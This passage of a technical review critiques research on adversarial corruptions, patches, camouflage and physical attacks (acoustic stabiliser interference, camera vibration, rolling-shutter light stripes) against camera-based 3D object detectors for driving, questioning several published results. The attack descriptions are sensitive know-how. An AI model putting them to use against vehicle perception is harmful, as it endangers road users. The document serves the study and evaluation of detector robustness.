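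The VoVNet version may also have seen the test images during training. Xie and colleagues found that its original weights started from a network trained on both the training and validation parts of nuScenes, which include those images. They retrained the detector from a starting point without this leak and measured an NDS of 0.456 on the full validation set. Wang and colleagues took their detectors from RoboBEV, but their appendix gives this one a clean NDS of 0.562 on the same set, which suggests that they used the original weights. If so, its scores are weak evidence of how it would perform on unfamiliar roads.

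The ResNet-101 version of PolarFormer is stronger evidence of the detector's robustness than the VoVNet version. Of all directly attacked detectors, it has the highest mAP under scaling and shifting, and it is second only to the VoVNet version under the other two corruptions. The share of mAP it retains is also near the top under every corruption.

It is unclear whether polar coordinates are the reason. *PolarFormer* (2022), which introduced the detector, reports a small gain on clean images, with an mAP of 0.396 for the polar version and 0.381 for a Cartesian one. The comparison doesn't cover corrupted images. Attacking both versions would test the explanation directly.

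If better geometry were the reason PolarFormer stands out, it should stand out most under the geometric corruption, but it stands out least there. Polar coordinates also can't correct a shifted image, so with the calibration from before the shift, even a detector that records bearings perfectly can be 8 degrees off.

### BEVDet's score of zero

Wang and colleagues suggest that BEVDet's data augmentation may have made it unreliable. Augmentation is a large part of the design, because Huang and colleagues built BEVDet mostly from existing modules and developed their own augmentation strategy for it. The strategy moves the images and also flips, scales and rotates the BEV map together with the true boxes, as *Fast-BEV* (2023) describes for a later detector that mainly follows it.

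This could plausibly make BEVDet vulnerable to geometric corruption, because in training the calibration always matches the moved image. But none of these operations changes colours or adds blur, and BEVDet also scores zero under those corruptions. Training BEVDet with and without the augmentation and attacking both versions would test the idea. Attacking Fast-BEV would also test it, because Fast-BEV should collapse too if the augmentation is the cause.

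RoboBEV's results for random corruption show how unusual the zero is. The table compares the share of NDS that detectors keep under random corruption, averaged over RoboBEV's three severity levels, with the share they keep under the attack. For BEVDet, the random-corruption columns give the range over its four versions.

| Detector | Random brightness (%) | Optimised colour (%) | Random blur (%) | Optimised blur (%) |
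|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 95 | 82 | 63 | 71 |
| PolarFormer, ResNet-101 | 94 | 79 | 70 | 80 |
| ORA3D | 92 | 85 | 60 | 69 |
| PETR, VoVNet 1600 | 85 | 65 | 55 | 47 |
| PETR, ResNet-50 | 78 | 50 | 63 | 53 |
| BEVDet | 54–69 | 0 | 53–69 | 0 |

The figures for random corruption come from the full validation set and those for optimised corruption from two scenes, so small differences mean little. Still, three of the detectors keep more of their score under the optimised blur than under RoboBEV's random blur, probably because RoboBEV's blur is longer and searching over the angles of a shorter one doesn't make up for that. The two versions of PETR keep 8 to 10 percentage points less of their score under the optimised blur, and BEVDet keeps at least 53 points less.

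Much of the ranking under optimised colour also appears in the random benchmark. DETR3D, PolarFormer and ORA3D keep the most performance under both random brightness and optimised colour, and both versions of PETR keep less. Wang and colleagues present BEVDet's failure as evidence that earlier benchmarks missed serious weaknesses. Without BEVDet, this comparison supports that criticism much less.

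Attacks with far more freedom have left BEVDet's scores above zero. Zhu and colleagues used the model's gradients to alter individual pixels, and at the strongest of seven settings BEVDet's mAP fell from 0.292 to 0.034 and its NDS from 0.372 to 0.092. The geometry of the shift alone wouldn't reduce the scores to zero either. The largest shift displaces an object 10 metres away by about 1.4 metres, so a detector that only misplaced its boxes would still match many nearby objects at the 2 and 4 metre thresholds.

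A fault in the code that feeds images to BEVDet would explain all three zeros. Detectors take different inputs, and BEVDet needs reduced images with colour values on a particular scale, plus a record of how the images were resized and cropped. If the attack code rescaled the colours twice or supplied the wrong record, BEVDet would get unusable input under every setting in the search. Its clean score could still look normal if it came from a standard test script that bypasses the attack code.

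Missing input can produce an NDS of exactly zero. Xie and colleagues tested detectors that combine cameras with LiDAR and found that the NDS fell to zero when they removed all the LiDAR points. This doesn't show that anything similar happened to BEVDet.

Data from the search should be enough to tell the two explanations apart. For colour and geometry, SimpleDIRECT's first query is the unmodified image. If BEVDet has no matches on that image, the input is faulty. If it starts with a normal number of matches and loses them as the search proceeds, the weakness is more likely to be real.

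Some faults might appear only when the code alters an image. To check for these, a tester could save the optimised images as ordinary files and run BEVDet's own test script on them. A score above zero would suggest a fault in the attack code. The RobustBEV code is public, so others can run both checks, but there seems to be no published replication of the result. Until someone runs the checks, BEVDet's zero is weak evidence about what optimisation can do.

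### PETR's collapse under motion blur

The VoVNet 800 version of PETR has the next lowest score, with its mAP falling from 0.341 to 0.010 under motion blur. This result is more credible because a second experiment supports it. In the five-frame comparison of search methods, the same detector lost almost three quarters of its matches under random search alone, so the collapse doesn't depend on a sophisticated search algorithm.

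PETR keeps 19% of its matches on those frames under SimpleDIRECT but only 3% of its mAP in the benchmark. The gap is partly due to the different frames, but mAP's equal weighting of classes and 10% recall limit also widen it. A detector that still finds a few cars but hardly any pedestrians, bicycles or buses can have an mAP close to zero.

Image size may be part of the cause. If the code blurs images after shrinking them, nine pixels cover twice as much of the scene in an image 800 pixels wide as in one 1,600 pixels wide. The VoVNet 1600 version keeps more of its mAP under blur (24%). However, the ResNet-50 version keeps 35% with images 1,408 pixels wide, so size can't be the only factor. The image network probably matters too, as it does in RoboBEV. Applying the same blur to the full-size images before shrinking them would remove the difference in effective strength.

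BEVDet's images are even smaller, so the 9-pixel blur may be unusually strong for it too. That might explain a low score under blur, but not a score of zero under colour corruption.

### Why brightness matters most

In the appendix, Wang and colleagues also vary hue, saturation and brightness one at a time on the five frames and five detectors they used to check the surrogate. Brightness appears to do the most damage, and they suggest that these detectors are sensitive to lighting.

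This differs from RoboBEV, where brightness is one of the mildest corruptions, probably because RoboBEV's brightness corruption only brightens images, while the attack can also darken them. Darkening is probably more harmful. In the comparison of search methods, the fixed setting that darkens images harmed the ResNet-50 PETR more than the one that brightens them, though both also changed hue and saturation. The same detector also keeps only 43% of its NDS under RoboBEV's separate "dark" corruption, compared with 78% under brightness.

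The attack also darkens images differently from a real loss of light. A camera with half the exposure records about half the light from every part of the scene, so a dark car stays slightly brighter than the shadow beneath it. The attack instead subtracts the same amount from every pixel and sets anything below zero to black. At full strength, every pixel with a brightness under 0.3 becomes black, and the car and its shadow merge. Part of the detectors' apparent sensitivity to lighting may come from this lost detail, and repeating the test with an attack that multiplies brightness by a constant factor would show how much.

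### What two scenes can support

The small sample of 80 frames from two drives limits how reliable every ranking in the benchmark can be. Consecutive frames often show the same cars from nearly the same place, so the sample contains much less information than 80 unrelated frames would.

The clean scores depend heavily on the choice of scenes. The VoVNet PolarFormer has an mAP of 0.429 on the two scenes and 0.500 on the full validation set, while the single-frame small BEVFormer drops from 0.189 to 0.132. The gap between them widens from 0.240 to 0.368. With shifts this large, a lead of 0.02 or 0.03, like the ResNet-101 PolarFormer's over ORA3D, could easily disappear with other scenes, but PETR's fall to 0.010 is far too large to disappear.

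Some entries for the base BEVFormer also look wrong. Its mAP is the same with and without earlier frames under colour corruption (0.187) and under scaling and shifting (0.131), even though its NDS differs. These matching scores suggest a copying error. Its clean mAP also falls from 0.319 to 0.294 when it uses earlier frames, although Wang and colleagues write that both sizes of BEVFormer do better on clean images with them. They may be referring to clean NDS, which does rise.

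Taking one frame from each of 80 validation scenes would give a better sample than taking 80 frames from two scenes. It would cover many more streets, kinds of weather and types of object, and resampling the scenes would give an error bar for each score. It would use the same number of queries and no more computing time, because the search treats each frame separately.

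## Reusing a corruption on later frames and other detectors

A search with up to 2,500 detector runs takes minutes, and by then the scene around a moving car has changed completely. An optimised corruption is therefore more worrying if it still works after the search, whether on later frames of the same drive, on a version of the detector that also uses earlier frames, or on a detector with a different design. Wang and colleagues tested reuse on later frames, both with and without BEVFormer's memory of earlier ones. They report no test on a detector with a different design, so the evidence on that case comes from other kinds of attack.

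### The study on the full validation set

The 150 validation scenes have about 40 annotated frames each. Wang and colleagues ran their search on the first frame of each scene and applied the resulting corruption to the next nineteen. They searched again on the 21st frame and applied the new corruption to the rest of the scene. This takes 300 searches for 6,019 frames. As a baseline, they tried five random corruptions on every frame and kept the most harmful.

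They attacked the small BEVFormer and, in the appendix, the VoVNet version of PolarFormer. The table gives mAP first and NDS second.

| Detector | Clean | Corruption | Colour | Scaling and shift | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer, small | 0.132 / 0.263 | Random | 0.122 / 0.252 | 0.112 / 0.244 | 0.120 / 0.247 |
| BEVFormer, small | 0.132 / 0.263 | Reused | 0.007 / 0.101 | 0.006 / 0.074 | 0.007 / 0.103 |
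| BEVFormer, small, earlier frames | 0.370 / 0.479 | Random | 0.307 / 0.373 | 0.258 / 0.338 | 0.299 / 0.370 |
| BEVFormer, small, earlier frames | 0.370 / 0.479 | Reused | 0.267 / 0.347 | 0.181 / 0.286 | 0.255 / 0.340 |
| PolarFormer, VoVNet | 0.500 / 0.562 | Random | 0.460 / 0.531 | 0.429 / 0.517 | 0.472 / 0.542 |
| PolarFormer, VoVNet | 0.500 / 0.562 | Reused | 0.019 / 0.253 | 0.014 / 0.164 | 0.021 / 0.280 |

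Taken at face value, the results show that the two detectors that process each frame separately lose at least 95% of their mAP when a corruption is reused, compared with 6% to 15% under random corruption. BEVFormer loses much less when it uses earlier frames.

Keeping a corruption for twenty frames, or about ten seconds, is more realistic for some faults than changing it every half second. For example, a camera knocked out of position stays that way, and a faulty sensor keeps its tint. Motion blur, however, changes direction and length whenever the car turns or brakes.

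A reused corruption also has to work on scenes that weren't part of the search. Between the first and the twentieth frame, a car travelling at 54 kilometres per hour covers about 140 metres, so it has passed nearly all the parked cars and barriers that were near it during the search. If the corruption depends on the positions of particular objects, its effect should weaken in later frames. Results grouped by the number of frames since the last search would show whether it does, but Wang and colleagues report only totals.

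### Five tries against thousands

Wang and colleagues stress that their method beats random corruption even though they searched only 5% of the frames. However, the attack was allowed more detector runs. The random baseline used five runs per frame, about 30,000 in all, while the 300 searches used up to 750,000 if each had the same limit as in the mini-set benchmark.

The difference is even larger on a searched frame. On average, the worst of five random draws is more harmful than five sixths of all settings, while the worst of 2,500 is more harmful than 99.96% of them. A fair control would be a random search with 2,500 tries on the same 300 frames, with the results reused in the same way. In the PETR comparison, where the budgets were nearly equal, random search accounted for most of the lost matches.

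The two methods also differ in that the random baseline picks new settings for every frame, so the image shifts and changes colour twice a second, while the reused corruption stays the same. This matters most for a detector that combines its current map with the previous one. Under random corruption, BEVFormer keeps 70% to 83% of its mAP when it uses earlier frames, compared with 85% to 92% when it doesn't. The shifts may be the reason, because maps built from differently displaced images don't line up. Keeping each random choice of settings for twenty frames would remove this difference between the methods.

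### A result in the wrong direction

The single-frame detectors scored much higher in the mini-set benchmark, which searched for the worst settings on every frame, than in the reuse study. The benchmark should have produced lower scores, because settings reused from another frame can't do more harm than a frame's own worst settings, though an imperfect search may miss those. The table gives the percentage of clean mAP that each detector keeps.

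| Detector | Procedure | Colour | Scaling and shift | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer, small | Search on every frame | 57 | 45 | 53 |
| BEVFormer, small | Reuse | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| PolarFormer, VoVNet | Search on every frame | 77 | 28 | 63 |
| PolarFormer, VoVNet | Reuse | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| BEVFormer, small, earlier frames | Images from the single-frame search | 65 | 51 | 45 |
| BEVFormer, small, earlier frames | Reuse | 72 | 49 | 69 |

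Wang and colleagues don't comment on the reversal. The benchmark covers only two scenes, which may be unusually easy. For that to explain the reversal, the scenes would have to be easy for both single-frame detectors under all three corruptions, but not for BEVFormer with earlier frames.

Earlier work on patches shows the expected pattern. In *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, Zhu and colleagues used gradients to optimise coloured patches on objects. They first made new patches for every frame, then patches that stayed on their objects for a whole scene, and finally one patch for each object class across the dataset. The table gives mAP for patches covering 5% of an object.

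| Detector | Clean | New patches in every frame | Same patches for a scene | One patch per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 0.298 | 0.084 | 0.119 | 0.145 |
| BEVDet | 0.292 | 0.030 | 0.038 | 0.036 |
| DETR3D | 0.347 | 0.060 | 0.163 | 0.155 |
| BEVFormer | 0.370 | 0.049 | 0.188 | 0.198 |

All four detectors do better when the patches have to stay the same across frames, even though Zhu and colleagues optimised these scene patches on every frame of the scene. The comparison isn't exact, because they attached the scene patches to objects in 3D and pasted the others onto the images. Still, a corruption that Wang and colleagues optimised on a single frame would probably lose more of its strength than the scene patches did.

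The scores under reused corruptions are also surprisingly similar. Colour, geometry and blur leave BEVFormer with an mAP of 0.007, 0.006 and 0.007, and PolarFormer with 0.019, 0.014 and 0.021. In the benchmark, PolarFormer's mAP ranged from 0.119 to 0.329. If three unrelated corruptions have almost the same effect, the cause may be something they share, such as the code that applies them.

PolarFormer's mAP and NDS are also hard to reconcile. Under reused blur it keeps 4% of its mAP, but the five error terms still contribute 0.27 to its NDS, compared with 0.31 on clean images. A class with less than 10% recall at 2 metres adds nothing to those terms, so most of the ten classes must still be above that limit, with matched boxes almost as accurate as before. An mAP of 0.021 then requires either recall just above 10% in nearly every class, which would be an unlikely coincidence, or false boxes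 that rank above the correct ones, so that precision drops below 10%. The search doesn't optimize for the second outcome, because the surrogate objective L depends on neither false boxes nor confidence.

Wang and colleagues don't state the corruption strength or the query limit for this study. Stronger settings would lower the scores, but they should also have made the random corruptions more harmful, and those did little damage. A fault in applying stored settings to later frames, or in collecting the predictions, could affect all three corruptions in the same way.

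One check is to run images through the same code with every setting at its clean value, which should reproduce the clean score. Another is to score the 300 searched frames separately from the other 5,719. If the searched frames score much better, the problem lies in the reuse. For now, the near-zero scores are weak evidence that corruptions transfer across time.

### Whether earlier frames protect a detector

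When a corruption is reused, BEVFormer keeps 49% to 72% of its mAP if it uses earlier frames and about 5% if it doesn't. Wang and colleagues suggest that earlier frames may make detectors more robust, but say this needs further investigation.

Clean earlier frames help a detector withstand an attack on the current frame. In a 2023 study, Xie and colleagues tested BEVDet4D and BEVDepth4D, which add features from one recent frame to BEVDet and BEVDepth. The attacks altered pixels or added patches in the current frame only. Averaged over the attacks, NDS was 0.159 for BEVDet4D versus 0.107 for BEVDet, and 0.214 for BEVDepth4D versus 0.149 for BEVDepth.

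In the reuse study, however, the earlier frames are corrupted too, so BEVFormer has no clean frames to use. If a single corrupted frame is nearly useless to the detector, it is hard to see how a series of such frames could restore 72% of its mAP. The near-zero scores of the single-frame version therefore look even less reliable.

Xie and colleagues also attacked BEVFormer on every frame and measured the error in its BEV features relative to their clean values. The error rose from 0.11 in the first frame to 0.27 in the third, then levelled off, staying between 0.22 and 0.28 through the eleventh. When they attacked only the eleventh frame, its error was 0.16, compared with 0.22 under the continuous attack.

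The effect of earlier frames on detection depended on model size. Under continuous attack, they raised the small BEVFormer's average NDS from 0.132 to 0.159 but lowered the base version's from 0.159 to 0.145. Wang and colleagues also report this pattern for the mini set, where the base version became slightly less robust.

The small BEVFormer may be a misleading case. Its clean mAP is 0.132 without earlier frames and 0.370 with them, whereas the base version's rises only from 0.346 to 0.417. Xie and colleagues list the same number of parameters for both small versions and don't mark the single-frame one as retrained. The single-frame version therefore seems to be the ordinary model with its memory switched off, a condition it wasn't trained for. That could make it fragile even if memory offers no protection.

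Zhu and colleagues made a better comparison by building their own single-frame BEVFormer. With patches that stayed the same for a scene, it had an NDS of 0.303, while the version with earlier frames scored 0.350. BEVDet scored 0.127 and BEVDet4D 0.175. The versions with earlier frames lead by about 0.05 in both pairs, but some of this lead already exists on clean images. If their BEVDet4D had the clean NDS of 0.457 that Xie and colleagues report, it kept 38% of its score, compared with 34% for BEVDet, so its extra protection looks small.

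It is also possible that, as in the mini-set benchmark, no search targeted the version with memory. In the full study, Wang and colleagues call the two versions "two target models" but don't say whether they ran a separate search for each. Even a separate search would start on the first frame of a scene, where BEVFormer has no earlier map and its memory has no effect.

A direct test would choose one corruption to maximise L over all twenty frames with BEVFormer's memory running. Testing each candidate corruption would take twenty detector runs, so this would be practical only on a sample of scenes. If the model still held up better than a properly trained single-frame version, its greater robustness could be attributed to the memory. The present results are consistent with that explanation, but an untargeted attack and a faulty control would explain them equally well.

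### Patches and pixel noise on other detectors

Zhu and colleagues found that pixel noise transfers better between detectors with similar architectures, and that whether the detectors build a BEV map has little effect on transfer. Xie and colleagues give fuller results for patches. They trained one patch per source detector to make the detector label every car as a pedestrian and every other object as a car. They then tested each patch on seven detectors by pasting it onto objects in new images.

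Any patch hides part of an object, so the table gives the percentage of mAP that each trained patch removes beyond what a random pattern of the same size removes.

| Patch trained on | BEVFormer, base, single frame | DETR3D | PETR, ResNet-50 | BEVDet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 22 | 25 | 73 | 47 |
| PETR | 9 | 13 | 51 | 35 |
| DETR3D | 2 | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| BEVFormer | 5 | 6 | 9 | 13 |
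| BEVDet | 2 | 7 | 4 | 9 |

How well a patch transfers depends heavily on the detector it was trained on. The patch trained on FCOS3D harms every other detector in the table more than that detector's own patch does. DETR3D, for example, loses 7% with its own patch and 25% with the one from FCOS3D. Weak transfer from DETR3D or BEVDet is therefore poor evidence of differences between architectures, because their patches hardly work even on the detectors they were trained on.

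Xie and colleagues conclude that BEVDet is less susceptible to these patches, but the figures don't support this for the patches that transfer well. BEVDet loses 47% to the patch from FCOS3D, about twice as much as BEVFormer or DETR3D.

A patch trained on nuScenes also worked on KITTI. On images of moderate difficulty, it lowered the score of PGD, a single-image detector like FCOS3D, from 54.5 to 37.2. A random patch, used as a control, lowered the score to 44.4, so optimisation accounts for only 7.2 of the 17.3 points lost.

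### Camouflage on a real car

The most recent evidence comes from a texture that covers a whole vehicle. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used CARLA, a driving simulator, to record an Audi from six cameras on another car. They compared BEVFormer's features with and without the Audi and used gradients to find a texture that shrinks the difference near the Audi. The idea is that other detectors build similar feature maps, so a car that leaves little trace in one may leave little in another.

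In the simulator, the average precision for the car fell from 0.618 to 0.191 on the base BEVFormer, the source model. It fell from 0.721 to 0.285 on the small version and from 0.514 to 0.381 on a tiny one. Two other versions, which also label the cells of the map, lost about half their score. All five detectors belong to the BEVFormer family, so these results don't show that the camouflage transfers between detector designs. The camouflage also halved the scores of three models with other designs, but those models only mark which parts of the map contain vehicles.

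Fine-tuning doesn't seem to explain the transfer, although Lyu and colleagues had fine-tuned all the models on the same 500 simulated samples, which might have made them more alike. Without fine-tuning, the small BEVFormer loses 61% of its score for the car, almost the same as with it.

A test on a real car included another detector design. The team printed the camouflage texture, stuck it to a full-size Audi and photographed the car with a six-camera rig. They counted how often a detector that found the car in normal paint missed it in camouflage. For comparison, they printed CNCA, an earlier camouflage designed to fool 2D detectors.

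| Detector | CNCA, missed (%) | New camouflage, missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer, base (source) | 30.0 | 49.6 |
| BEVFormer, small | 29.5 | 47.0 |
| BEVDet, ResNet-50 | 42.8 | 64.4 |
| BEVDet, ResNet-50, class-balanced training | 35.0 | 42.1 |

The team optimised the texture on BEVFormer, but the ordinary BEVDet missed the car more often than BEVFormer did, so an attack can transfer to a depth-based detector. The BEVDet that saw rare classes more often during training missed the car much less, so training also matters.

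It is less clear how much of this comes from optimising against BEVFormer. CNCA already hides the car from BEVDet in 35% to 43% of cases, and the team did not test a random pattern on the real car. They also counted a car as missed unless a predicted box overlapped the true one by at least half, so the misses include cars that a detector found but placed badly.

### Why natural corruptions may transfer differently

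Patches and camouflage have far more adjustable values than a natural corruption. Xie and colleagues' patches have 30,000 colour values, and training over many images favours patterns that generalise. A natural corruption has 12 to 24 settings, which Wang and colleagues fit to one detector and usually to one frame.

The camouflage also depended on access to BEVFormer's internal features. When Lyu and colleagues optimised the texture on the detector's output scores instead, the average precision fell only from 0.618 to 0.564 on the source model and from 0.721 to 0.683 on the small BEVFormer. A black-box search can use only the outputs, but the search is easier than optimising a texture because it involves few settings and may change the whole image.

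On the other hand, a corruption with few settings has less room to exploit the quirks of one model. Shifting an image gives every detector that relies on the old calibration the same wrong direction to each object, and making it too dark hides the same objects from all of them. These corruptions could transfer well because they remove or misplace information that every detector needs. There is evidence that adversarial blur transfers between image classifiers, but classifiers don't have to locate objects in 3D, so the result may not carry over to 3D detectors.

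The mini-set benchmark gives a rough limit on transfer between detectors. Optimised blur cut the mAP of the VoVNet 800 version of PETR to 0.010, but the ResNet-101 PolarFormer still had an mAP of 0.229 under the worst blur the search found for it. If that search came close to the true worst case, PETR's blur can't lower PolarFormer's mAP much below 0.229, and its effect would be largely specific to PETR.

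A direct test of this would run each of the ten detectors on the images optimised for the other nine. That would take about 7,200 detector runs per corruption, fewer than three full searches on a single frame. As with the patches, the test would also need random corruptions of equal strength as a control.

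## Producing motion blur and colour change in real cameras

Wang and colleagues corrupt images that a camera has already recorded. To harm a moving car, an attacker would have to make its cameras record the chosen blur or colour change. Several teams have tried this with sound that disturbs a camera or light that flickers too fast for people to see. Nearly all attacked image classifiers or 2D detectors, which draw boxes on the image but don't estimate positions in metres.

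### Blur that a moving camera could cause

Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, used gradients to find natural-looking motion blur that makes image classifiers give the wrong label. A single photograph doesn't show how anything in it was moving, so their attack, ABBA, makes up the motion. A separate network picks out the main object, and ABBA chooses one movement for the object and another for the background. It then combines copies of the picture in which both have moved a little further each time:

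new image = Σ k_i × (object after i steps + background after i steps)

The weights k_i add up to 1, and the object's weights can differ from the background's. Each movement can cover up to 40% of the image's width or height, while the smear in the main attack on 3D detectors is only 9 pixels long.

The table gives the percentage of images that fooled each classifier. The team prepared all the blurs on Inception v3, so the other columns measure how well the blurs transfer to other classifiers.

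| Blur | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weights for every pixel | 89.2 | 65.5 | 65.8 | 71.2 |
| ABBA | 65.6 | 31.2 | 29.7 | 33.5 |
| One motion for the whole image | 62.4 | 29.8 | 28.8 | 34.1 |
| Background only | 30.9 | 11.6 | 10.1 | 12.9 |
| Object only | 21.0 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| Optimised motion, equal weights | 36.4 | 20.8 | 18.5 | – |
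| Gaussian blur | 34.7 | 22.7 | 18.4 | 26.1 |

Choosing weights for every pixel works best, but the resulting image looks like noise rather than motion. Moving the object and background separately adds only 3 percentage points over moving them together on Inception v3, and almost nothing when the attack is transferred to other models. This small gain makes the finding more relevant to cars, because a shaking camera blurs the whole picture.

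The weights matter much more. When everything moves at a constant speed, all the copies have equal weight. In a separate run, equal weights reduced ABBA's success rate from 65.3% to 36.4%, so nearly half of its success depends on weights that Guo and colleagues concede nobody can control in the real world. With equal weights, ABBA does hardly better than Gaussian blur, which smears the image evenly in all directions and can be adjusted only in strength.

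Wang and colleagues' blur also has a setting that makes the weights increase from one end of the smear to the other. A real camera can produce uneven weights by changing speed, because it collects less light from the parts of its path that it crosses faster. At the setting's extreme, the weights fall to zero at one end, which would require the camera to move infinitely fast there.

Guo and colleagues then tested whether a moving camera could reproduce such blurs, using a neighbourhood with 70 cars in the AirSim simulator. They fixed the weights as equal, gave the object and background the same motion, and moved the simulated camera to match. The resulting images fooled Inception v3 in 85.3% of cases but the other three classifiers in only 10% to 15%. Images computed without moving the camera had fooled those three in 83% to 90% of cases.

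Transfer therefore fell to almost nothing when camera movement caused the blur. This may be because a moving camera shifts nearby objects more than distant ones, while the computed blur shifts them equally. The number of trials is unclear, because most of the published percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of cars out of 70.

The team also moved a phone while photographing a few objects, including a cup, and Inception v3 mislabelled the pictures. They adjusted the phone's movement by trial and error, so these examples show that blur from a real camera can cause errors, but not how often this happens.

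### Sound that misleads a stabiliser

Some cameras have a motion sensor and a stabiliser, which moves the lens or image sensor to cancel out shaking. *Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) used sound to make the motion sensor report movement that wasn't happening. The stabiliser then corrected for this movement and blurred an image that would have been sharp.

The attack searches over four false movements: sideways, up and down, towards the scene, and rotation around the viewing direction. Together they can produce straight, radial and circular smears. The search uses Bayesian optimisation with black-box access, reading only the detector's boxes, labels and confidence scores. To hide an object, it minimises

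w₁ × box confidence × class confidence + w₂ × size of the image change

where w₁ and w₂ set the balance between hiding the object and keeping the blur small. Unlike the surrogate objective L, this formula doesn't need the true boxes, because the attacker can start from the detector's own prediction for the object.

Ji and colleagues first simulated the blur on 200 images from each of two driving datasets, BDD100K and KITTI. They attacked four 2D detectors (YOLO V3, V4 and V5 and Faster R-CNN) and YOLO 3D from Baidu's Apollo driving system. Even for YOLO 3D, they scored only whether the attack hid, created or relabelled an object, and did not measure how many metres its detected position shifted.

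The attack hid objects in 100% of cases and created a false road user, traffic light or stop sign in 87.9%. In 95.1% of cases, it relabelled one of these objects as something irrelevant to driving, or an irrelevant object as one of these. Success rates were much lower when the attacker needed a specific class, at 17% to 46% for creating an object and 17% to 34% for relabelling one.

The perfect hiding rate doesn't show how much the search contributed, because a strong enough blur hides any object and the team reports no comparison with a random search. In their preliminary test, some blurs applied in photo-editing software with randomly adjusted settings already made YOLO V3 miss a car or label it as a bus, a bottle or a person.

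### The test in a moving car

For the physical test, Ji and colleagues mounted a phone in a car that also carried the sound source, and drove through four kinds of scene. They ran Faster R-CNN on the recorded video. The table gives each attack's goal and the percentage of frames in which the attack succeeded.

| Scene | Hiding | Creating | Altering |
|---|---|---|---|
| City lane | Person, 98.1 | Truck, 17.1 | Car to bus, 81.4 |
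| City crossroad | Car, 100 | Bus, 75.7 | Car to boat, 54.4 |
| Tunnel | Car, 100 | Truck, 43.9 | Traffic light to person, 15.0 |
| Campus road | Car, 95.2 | Person, 37.9 | Car to person, 21.7 |
| Average | 98.3 | 43.7 | 43.1 |

The averages for creating and altering are much lower than the simulated 87.9% and 95.1%, but here each attack had to produce one particular class. In simulation, attacks with this requirement succeeded against Faster R-CNN in 38% to 41% of cases for creating and 21% to 31% for altering. The phone results are slightly better than these, perhaps because the team chose goals that looked achievable in each scene.

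Each percentage comes from one five-second video of 150 frames. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the 1,800 images amount to only twelve trials. This could explain why the success rates for creating and altering vary so much between scenes.

The test also gives some evidence about whether one blur can be reused across frames. The team optimised each blur on one clear image, then kept the same sound on for the whole video. The car travelled about 28 to 42 metres during the video, at 20 to 30 kilometres per hour. The attack still hid objects in nearly every frame, although any strong blur might have done the same. The altered labels are better evidence that the attacker controlled the blur, since an arbitrary blur would be unlikely to make the detector label a car as a boat in half of the frames.

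A useful control would be a sound that disturbs the stabiliser just as strongly but has randomly chosen settings. For comparison, Ji and colleagues tested only ordinary noises such as speech, which hardly affected the motion sensor. They also didn't test the built-in cameras of an autonomous car, and they write that "it's not clear what products today are at risk". The attack only works on cameras with a stabiliser that relies on a motion sensor.

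*TPatch* (2024) combines blur caused by sound with a printed patch that is meant to take effect only when the image blurs. Limited control over the sound can make a particular blur hard to produce, so the method first estimates which blurs are easy to cause and uses those.

Sound can also move the whole picture. *Banshee* (2026) describes an acoustic attack on tracking cameras on motorised stabilising mounts, and reports movements much larger than typical blur. The effect is closer to Wang and colleagues' geometric corruption than to their motion blur, but the target is a visual tracker, not a 3D detector.

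### Shaking a camera without a stabiliser

In *Giving AI a Headache* (June 2026), Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues from Los Alamos National Laboratory tested the effect of sound on a webcam that has no stabiliser. They filmed 100 ordinary photographs on a monitor, with and without sound, and ran the 2D detector YOLO11 on the videos. At some frequencies, the detection rate fell by nearly 10% and the average confidence by over 7%. The detector missed some objects, mislabelled others and reported a few that weren't there.

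The team chose which frequencies to study in depth by looking for visible vibration or distortion in the video, not by searching for the settings that harmed YOLO11 most. The result is therefore closer to a random corruption than an optimised one, and it can't show how much worse the effect would be if someone tuned the sound to the detector.

The detection rate is also an unusual measure, because it is the share of the detector's boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5. An object that gets no box is not counted, and a confident false box raises the rate. The published fall could therefore understate the damage.

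Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues suggest that their method could work from farther away than earlier acoustic attacks, but they didn't test this. They fixed the webcam to the speaker, so the vibration could pass straight into the camera. They tested only one camera model, which filmed still pictures on a screen. The study shows that strong vibration can disturb a detector even when the camera has no stabiliser, but it doesn't show that sound from the roadside could do the same to a car.

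### Coloured stripes from flickering light

Many digital cameras have a rolling shutter, which records an image row by row. If the light changes colour during the recording, different rows capture different colours. When the changes are fast enough, people see steady light but the camera records coloured stripes.

In *Invisible Perturbations*, Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2021) used this effect to make the image classifier ResNet-101 mislabel objects. They modelled mathematically how the camera records the light, then used gradients to find a colour sequence that produces a chosen wrong label. The attacker can't control when the camera starts recording, so the stripes can appear at any height in the image. The optimisation therefore averages over many stripe positions, as well as viewing angles, lighting and colour errors.

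Not every wrong label worked as a target, so the team first ran a short attack to see which labels the classifier tended towards, then chose targets from those. In simulation, attacks using the three best targets for each of five objects succeeded in 35% to 99% of cases. With a real lamp and camera, the classifier labelled a coffee mug as perfume in 84% of 167 images from different viewpoints, and in 72% of 194 images at a longer exposure.

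These results depend heavily on exposure time and ambient light. As the exposure gets longer, neighbouring rows collect almost the same light, which smooths out the stripes until the attack stops working. Bright ambient light also weakens the attack. Sayles and colleagues expect it to be useful in dim places or under controlled indoor lighting, so it is poorly suited to a car in daylight.

The stripes also differ from the colour change in the attack on 3D detectors, which alters every pixel in an image in the same way. The lamp produces a multicoloured pattern whose edges may confuse a classifier even if a uniform tint wouldn't. The mug result therefore doesn't show that anyone could produce the optimised colour settings in a real camera. An attacker could cause a more uniform tint with a steady coloured lamp, but people would see it too.

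Other studies examine the effect in settings closer to driving. *They See Me Rollin'* (2021) reports a rolling-shutter attack on seven cameras, followed by partly simulated tests on driving and surveillance images, in which object detectors performed significantly worse. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) targets sign recognition in a moving car. This is harder than attacking the image of a mug on a table, because the stripes have to stay in place on the sign while the sign's position and size in the image change.

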